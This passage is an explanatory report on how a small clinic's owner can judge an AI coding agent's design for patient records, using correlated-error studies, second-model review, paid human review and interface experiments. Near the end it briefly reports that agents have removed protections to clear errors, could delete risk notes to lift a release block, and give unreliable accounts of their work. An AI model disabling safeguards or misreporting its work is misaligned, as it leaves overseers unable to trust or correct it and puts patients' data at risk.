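Others disagree. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models cannot deserve trust because they have no internal process for testing, withdrawing or defending a claim. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori defend the middle position that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert.

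The owner doesn't have to settle this, but she does have to decide what to do with the agent's answers. One view, *preemptionism*, holds that if a source is reliably better than you, its verdict should replace your own reasons, since mixing in your own would only make you less accurate. Lange objects that the source may have missed something you know, and that an AI gives few signs when it fails. He would treat its output as one strong reason among others. By default the user still defers to an AI that has earned authority, but she holds back in any of four situations:

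- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the user knows something that the system probably didn't consider.

At least the first two apply to the clinic's record protection. Nobody has validated the agent for medical records, and Deng and colleagues found that agents often get access control wrong. The owner can therefore hold off on accepting this decision while recognizing that the agent knows far more about software than she does.

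Even writers who expect AI systems to take on more authority set conditions on it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) want trust to rest on a system's demonstrated competence and on claims people can test. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) counts a tool as a legitimate authority for a task when the user understands what it can and cannot do, as when a researcher has it summarise articles she has already selected. The owner has no such understanding of how her agent protects records.

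### How often models make the same mistake

A second model is useful only if it tends to be right where the first is wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this fails, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For pairs of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

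In one set of 14,042 questions answered by 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33%. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Mistakes in the official answers may explain part of the overlap, since two models that were both right would then count as sharing an error.

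More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Newer models are therefore not necessarily more independent. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, so switching companies helps only a little. Product names can also be misleading. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

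Some of the models also marked the others' answers. Each marker overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated stronger models because it couldn't recognise right answers to questions it had got wrong.

Asking many models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so some model had the right answer on about nine in ten of the questions the majority got wrong, though with 15 models a few of those will have been lucky guesses. In such cases, an owner who goes by the majority would discard a dissenting answer that was worth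 following up.

### What a second model's approval is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that a design has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and that a second model approves 90% of sound designs. Out of 1,000 designs, it would approve 720 of the 800 sound ones. If it also approves 30% of the 200 flawed ones, then 60 of the 780 approved designs are flawed, or about 8%. If errors it shares with the first model lead it to approve 70% of the flawed ones, then 140 of the 860 approved designs are flawed, or about 16%.

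| Share of flawed designs that the second model approves | Risk of a flaw after it approves | Risk of a flaw after it objects |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 64% |
| 70% | 16% | 43% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

Approval multiplies the odds that the design is sound by

P(approves | sound) ÷ P(approves | flawed)

where each P is the probability that the model approves a design of that kind. In the first row this is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into 12 to 1. In the last row it is 1, so the approval changes nothing. Goldman calls an adviser like this a *non-discriminating reflector*, because it is just as likely to agree with the first adviser when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

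An objection from the second model remains more informative than an approval when that model misses many flaws. Even if it misses 70% of them, its objection raises the probability that the design is flawed from 20% to 43%.

We can't tell which row is realistic from the measurements of shared errors, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. The owner also needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first is. If it were wrong half the time, and the two agreed in 60% of those cases, the second model would repeat 30% of the first one's errors. If it were wrong 80% of the time, and they agreed in 87% of those cases, it would repeat about 70%. The 50% and 80% rates are guesses, and nobody has measured the actual rate for design decisions.

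A third model may add much less than the second did, because it may make the same errors. For example, the two models might each approve 30% of flawed designs, with an 8% risk of a flaw remaining after the second model approves. The third model's approval then cuts that risk to under 3% if its errors are independent of the second's, but leaves it at 8% if its errors are exactly the same.

### Briefing the second model

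Goldman describes two ways a second adviser can be at least partly independent of the first. The second adviser can form a view without relying on the first, as a second eyewitness does, or can hear the first adviser's reasons and then look for objections the first never considered. The owner can ask for an independent view in one conversation and for objections to the existing design in another, so that the design doesn't influence the independent view.

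In the first conversation, she pastes her list of needs without mentioning that an app exists and asks, "How would you protect the patients' notes and back them up? For each protection, say where it runs and what it prevents." She then compares the answer with the coding agent's decision list. If the second model puts the record checks on the server and the agent put them in the browser, she can see the difference without knowing which is right. She should also look for anything that appears only in the second model's answer, such as a log of who opened which notes, because it may be a requirement she never thought to state.

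In the second conversation she gives the model the project itself, because the agent's summary wouldn't mention anything the agent had left out of the project. She might write: "Someone built this app for a physiotherapy clinic. Here is what the clinic needs. Find the places where the app fails to meet those needs. For each one, name the file and give me steps that would show the failure on a trial copy. Where you find nothing, tell me what you examined." She doesn't mention that she likes the app or that it opens on Monday, because either could invite a sycophantic answer. The last sentence of the request lets the model report what it examined instead of inventing a fault.

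No experiment seems to have tested these particular requests, but she can test the second model herself. She knows from her restore test that the backups were on the wrong server, so she can give the model a copy of the project from before the repair, without mentioning the backups, and see whether it finds the fault. If it misses the fault, she shouldn't put much weight on its approval of the record protection. Finding it would be only mildly encouraging, because the model could still miss other kinds of flaw.

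### When to pay for a human expert, and whom to choose

A second model's approval rarely removes the need for a person's review when the possible loss is large. On the owner's earlier figures (a $500 review, a 60% chance of finding a flaw, a $40,000 loss), the review pays for itself whenever the risk of a flaw is above about 2%. If the model's approval cuts that risk from 20% to 7.7%, the review still saves an expected 0.077 × 0.6 × $40,000, or about $1,850. Flaws that one reviewer has missed may be harder for the next to find, but even with a 30% chance of finding them, the expected saving is about $920. At the original 60%, the second model would have to catch over 92% of flawed designs before its approval made the review not worth $500.

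Paying for a person's opinion also makes sense when two models disagree about something important that she can't settle with a test, and just before a step she can't undo, such as moving 900 patients' notes.

Goldman's five kinds of evidence are more useful for judging a programmer than for judging a model. She can start with a recommendation, perhaps from her professional association or from another clinic that has had its software reviewed. The programmer's credentials have to match the question. A friend who programs video games may know little about protecting medical records, and a security specialist may know little about health-data law, so she needs a lawyer or the regulator for legal questions. To check a programmer's track record, she can ask a previous client with similar data what the programmer found that the client hadn't known about. Interests matter too, because someone who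 hopes to be paid for rebuilding the app has a reason to find it hopeless. It is safer to pay for the review alone and have someone else do the repairs.

She should also ask how he will do the review. If he pastes the code into the model that wrote it and passes on the answer, she has paid $500 for the model's opinion, which she already had. AI tools can still help a reviewer who knows what to look for and checks their output.

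### What to bring to a one-hour review

Suppose the $500 buys an hour's conversation and some time to prepare. Her app probably has thousands of lines of code, far too many to read carefully in that time, so much depends on what the owner tells the programmer to look at. A few days ahead, she gives him access to the code and the trial copy, and sends him:

- her list of needs, including the budget and the shared login, so that he judges the design against a small clinic's needs and not a bank's
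- the decision list, with the choices that involve patients' data or money at the top
- the results of her tests, with the exact steps, so that he can see what they left out
- the outcome she fears most, in one sentence: "A stranger posts 900 patients' treatment notes online."

She starts the hour with that last sentence and asks how it could happen with this app. It is better if he answers before hearing the agent's reasons, which could anchor him as easily as anyone else. He can then follow one patient's notes through the code, from the request to the screen and into the backups. Her other main question is "What should I have asked for and didn't?", because an expert may quickly name a requirement she would never have thought of.

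In the last ten minutes they write down what he examined, what he didn't, what has to change before patients use the app, and how she can check for herself that each change worked. If he only says the app looks fine, she won't know which parts he looked at. These suggestions are based on judgement, because nobody seems to have measured how much a short review of an AI-built design achieves.

### When the expert and the model disagree

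Suppose the programmer objects to 60% of flawed designs and 5% of sound ones, and his mistakes are independent of the second model's. The table combines these invented rates with the more favourable earlier case, where the second model approves 90% of sound designs and 30% of flawed ones, and the initial risk of a flaw is 20%.

| Second model | Programmer | Risk of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 3% |
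| Approves | Objects | 50% |
| Objects | Approves | 42% |
| Objects | Objects | 95% |

When the two disagree, both opinions still count as evidence. In the third row, the risk is still 42% even though the more expensive adviser has approved the design, because he misses 40% of flaws in an hour-long review and the model may have found one of them. So she should show him the model's objection and ask him to look specifically at that part of the code.

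She should then find the exact statement they disagree about. She can often test it. For example, if they disagree about whether the server sends notes to anyone who asks, she can repeat her test with the two invented patients. Sometimes the disagreement disappears once both have the same facts about the clinic, such as the shared login. She should take a dispute about the law to the regulator. If they agree on the facts but one would spend $60 a month and the other $200 for a faster recovery, the choice is hers, because she knows what a lost day costs the clinic.

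Asking each of them what result would show they were wrong is more useful than letting them argue until one gives up. Such an argument is a poor way to decide because the model will always have another reply, and in the experiment where advisers argued with students, GPT-5 got students to agree more often than the human advisers did.

If she still can't tell who is right, she can compare how bad each possible mistake would be. If she follows the programmer and pays $300 for an extra protection she didn't need, she loses $300. If she follows the model and the programmer was right, strangers may read her patients' notes. Here the cautious choice is to follow the programmer, or to keep the notes on paper until someone can resolve the matter. In other cases the cautious choice is to follow the model. If the programmer suggests dropping the nightly backups to save money and the model objects,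 she should keep the backups.

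## How tools can present designs so that users check them

So far the clinic owner has had to ask for everything herself, including the list of decisions, the case against the design and the tests. The company that makes the coding agent could build these steps into the product. It also controls things she can't change with a prompt, such as whether the app can go online while a known risk is unresolved.

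A change to the tool helps an owner most if it makes her better at telling faulty choices from sound ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that owners who read the agent's usual report send 30% of the faulty choices and 25% of the sound ones to a programmer. If a new format raises these figures to 60% and 55%, owners have only become more suspicious of everything, and they pay for many needless checks. If it raises the first figure to 60% and leaves the second at 25%, they have become better at telling the two apart.

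Researchers have tested several measures in roughly this way, but on exam questions, medical facts and guesses about jars of beans, not on designs.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The clearest improvement in discrimination, readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, comes from the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which varied the wording of explanations as well as their length. The model explained each answer as if it were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of the probability it assigned internally to that answer. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to this probability, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. The table shows discrimination as an AUROC.

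| Model | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording | Model's internal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| PaLM2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Calibration improved too. For GPT-3.5, the average gap between readers' confidence and the model's accuracy fell from 26 to 15 percentage points.

These results are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers scored 0.65, still better than 0.59. Another experiment, with 81 people and less formulaic wording, gave similar results.

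Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could see which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they could not come up with better ones. The clinic owner would be in the same position, except that she can send the doubtful choices to a programmer.

This would be harder to do for a design. With a multiple-choice question, the tool can read off the probability the model gives to each letter, but a decision about where to check patients' logins has no fixed set of options. The tool could instead use the agent's own estimate of success, but in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, such estimates were not much better than chance. The owner would therefore learn little even from wording that matched them perfectly.

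Telling a model to sound doubtful can also introduce errors into its explanations. The prompts for the "not sure" versions asked the model to explain why it was unsure, and it then raised doubts about right answers. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that they then have the same velocity, but its short "not sure" explanation ended by naming a different, wrong answer. It may be safer for a tool to show the confidence level separately and leave the explanation unchanged.

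### Uncertainty for a whole answer or for its parts

It seems better to give each part of an app its own confidence level than to give one for the whole app, because the owner can then see which choices to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether this helps. They gave 192 American adults without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a small version of GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

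A quarter of the participants saw no sign of uncertainty, and another quarter saw one percentage for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram of the model's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Correct final answers |
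|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy or helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Shading words in a warning colour raised agreement with the AI by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, although most designers would expect it to lower agreement.

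By contrast, participants who saw scores for each argument checked outside sources less often. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that people used the scores instead of checking outside sources. Some of the skipped checks may have been unnecessary, since the drop in searches was mainly on questions the AI had answered correctly. But participants who saw the scores also clicked on fewer links when the AI was wrong.

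The displays differed in the source of their scores as well as their level of detail. The shading came from the probability of each word, while the other scores came from asking the model how sure it was and were often too high. Accurate scores might have helped people more. For now, a figure such as "95% secure" next to the clinic's record protection could do harm if the owner accepted it instead of running the test with two invented patients.

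### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions with ordinary advice from GPT-4o. They recruited 400 Americans to answer two hard reasoning questions from law school admission tests and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice randomly chosen to be good or bad, and then answered again.

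One group saw the same disclaimer after every piece of advice, reminding them to verify the advice and adapt it to their own problem. Another saw uncertain words highlighted. A third saw the reasoning but had to work out the final answer themselves. The table covers the law school questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The ratio in the last column is the second figure divided by the third, calculated from unrounded data. A ratio of 1 means no discrimination.

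| Measure | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting mostly made people follow less advice, whether right or wrong. Hiding the answer seemed to do better, but its ratio was not reliably different from that of ordinary advice. The ratio can also make a method look better when it only lowers reliance. If people followed 20% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice, the ratio would rise to 2, but the gap would still be ten points, as it was with ordinary advice.

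Only the disclaimer reliably improved the ratio, and there are good reasons to doubt it would help the clinic owner. It had no such effect on the bean estimates. The researchers compared ratios 12 times across the two tasks, and 12 independent comparisons would have about a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

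None of the measures reliably improved people's final answers. On the law school questions, participants got 36% right alone and 46% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Their confidence didn't help them choose, because it rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

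All three measures made people rate the advice as less helpful. Hiding the answer to the bean questions also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate. The share who followed good advice fell from 91% to 67% by the researchers' broadest definition, which counts any move towards the advice. Some people may have decided that working out the answer wasn't worth the trouble.

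### Making users commit to an answer first

A tool can also hold back its answer until the user has given her own. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing an interface so that people must think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. The best-known study of cognitive forcing is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technique reduced overreliance there, but that people rated it less useful than interfaces that let them act quickly.

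Newer studies show that answering first does not prevent overreliance. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered before seeing any advice, yet those who got ordinary advice still switched to wrong advice 56% of the time when it differed from their own answer. They also rejected correct advice 34% of the time. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

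The method may be least useful to people who are unsure of their answer. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) asked 121 people to read short summaries of companies' calls with investors and predict whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. They were told the AI was either 51% accurate, which is hardly better than tossing a coin, or 80% accurate.

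When the AI disagreed with them, the more confident participants adopted its prediction 16% of the time if they had read that it was 51% accurate, little better than a coin toss, and 30% of the time if they had read that it was 80% accurate. The less confident participants adopted it 40% and 45% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also claim that controlling people's confidence could improve results by nearly 50%, but they calculated this by comparing confident and less confident decisions and did not test a tool that controls confidence.

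The clinic owner would be one of the less confident participants if a tool asked her to design the record protection first. It would be better to ask her about things she knows, such as what she must never lose and how long the clinic can manage without the app, before showing her the backup plan. The tool could then ask her to predict, from the agent's description, what would happen to the records if the server broke tonight. If she can't answer, she has learned that she doesn't understand the plan, and the tool can run a restore test and show her the result. Nobody seems to have tested questions like these on non-experts.

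### Checkpoints that people can click through

Other tools make the user approve each stage of the work. Islam and colleagues built one for systematic literature reviews, which are surveys of all the research on a question. The AI drafts the search terms, summaries and report, but a person must approve the search, choose the papers and validate the final report.

The researchers had 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, try the tool for about 15 minutes, then asked how far they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. On a five-point scale, 22 people (35%) chose one of the two highest ratings, 22 were neutral and 19 chose one of the two lowest. The researchers conclude that about a third would accept unchecked summaries despite the mandatory checkpoints.

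This finding is about the trust people reported, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone skipped a check. They also had no version without checkpoints for comparison, so the checkpoints may have made people more careful than they would otherwise have been. The finding does show that requiring approval can't guarantee that people will be inclined to check. The clinic owner could press "Approve" under the backup plan without checking it, just as she might accept a website's terms without reading them.

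Some participants, however, asked for more and clearer manual checkpoints, and the tool's usability ratings were fairly good. People may resent a check less when they can see its purpose.

Islam and colleagues suggest making checkpoints more demanding where a mistake would do more harm. For example, the user might have to open a cited source before approving the final report, but only click once to approve minor steps. They haven't tested this, but it could improve discrimination in a way that equally demanding checkpoints can't, because it directs the user's effort to particular choices. In the clinic's app, one click could be enough for the page layout, while the record protection would have to pass a test.

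### Stopping work on an unresolved risk

A tool could also block an app's release until someone has dealt with every risk the agent has noticed. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, some flaws, such as the missing password check, came from unfinished tasks that the agent had marked in the code. The researchers explain that an agent can lose track of these notes as a project grows, and that nothing outside the agent ensures anyone deals with them before release. A tool could search the code for such notes, explain each one in plain words, and disable the affected feature until someone has dealt with the unfinished task.

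This is selective, so it could help the owner tell flawed designs from sound ones without making them suspicious of everything. But it would miss most flaws. Unfinished tasks caused only about 6% of the critical and high-severity flaws in the audit. In the replay experiment, the agent recognised the risk in about a fifth of the runs in which a flaw returned. Stopping all of those runs and repairing the code would have reduced the share of runs with a flaw from about 26% to 20%.

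An owner who wants to open on Monday could see such a block as one more error message and ask the agent to remove it, and agents have removed protections before to clear an error. If the tool checks only for notes about risks, the agent can clear the block by deleting them. The tool should therefore require evidence of a repair, such as a passed test on the server, and let only a person override the block. Developers would also have to avoid training agents to finish quickly above all else, since an agent that never writes down a risk would never trigger the block. No experiment seems to have tested how users respond to such a block.

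### A rewritten report for the clinic

The agent's original report had four reassuring sentences in no particular order. The version below illustrates how a tool might present the same choices. Nobody has tested this format.

For example, a tool that builds a booking app for patients can first show the question its user must answer before the app opens, which is whether patients need to read their treatment notes in the app from Monday. The tool can explain that the notes stay switched off until the user answers, and that booking works without them. It can then group its design decisions by what a mistake could do, with the assumptions and tests for each. Mistakes in record protection or backups could expose or destroy patients' records. Code in the browser checks that visitors have logged in and that the record is theirs, but the server doesn't check, and requests sent without using the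 app's pages haven't been tested. A copy of every record goes into the project folder each night, which assumes that nobody uploads the folder and that the server's disk keeps working. Restoring the records on another server hasn't been tested. Mistakes in reminders could lose money or appointments. An outside company receives patients' phone numbers and sends the texts. The design assumes about 30 messages a day and has no spending limit, and sending a message to a real phone hasn't been tested. The page layout can come last because it is easy to change later. It puts the calendar at the top and the booking button under it, assuming that most visitors want to book, and tests show that the page opens on a phone and a laptop.

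The question comes first because only the owner can answer it and one of the answers removes most of the danger. If she reads no further, the notes are still switched off.

The report lists where each protection runs and what nobody has tested, without claiming that anything is secure. An agent could write this even if it had not realised that the record protection is faulty. The owner might not spot the fault either, but she can see that both choices in the most serious group are untested. A programmer would probably recognise the problem from the words "no check on the server".

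The tool should fill in the test results from its own records of what ran, because agents' claims about their work are often unreliable. It could also offer the arguments for and against each serious choice to owners who want them. Showing all of these arguments by default could make the report so long that people read only the question at the top.

The grouping depends on the agent's judgement, so a fixed rule should put anything that involves patients' data in the first group. The agent can also leave a choice out of the report. The report's tidiness is another risk, since the people who saw medical answers divided into scored arguments did less checking of their own.

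Researchers could test whether the format works by giving clinic owners reports on apps with known faults, half in the old style and half in the new. They would then count how many faulty choices and how many sound ones each group sent to a programmer.
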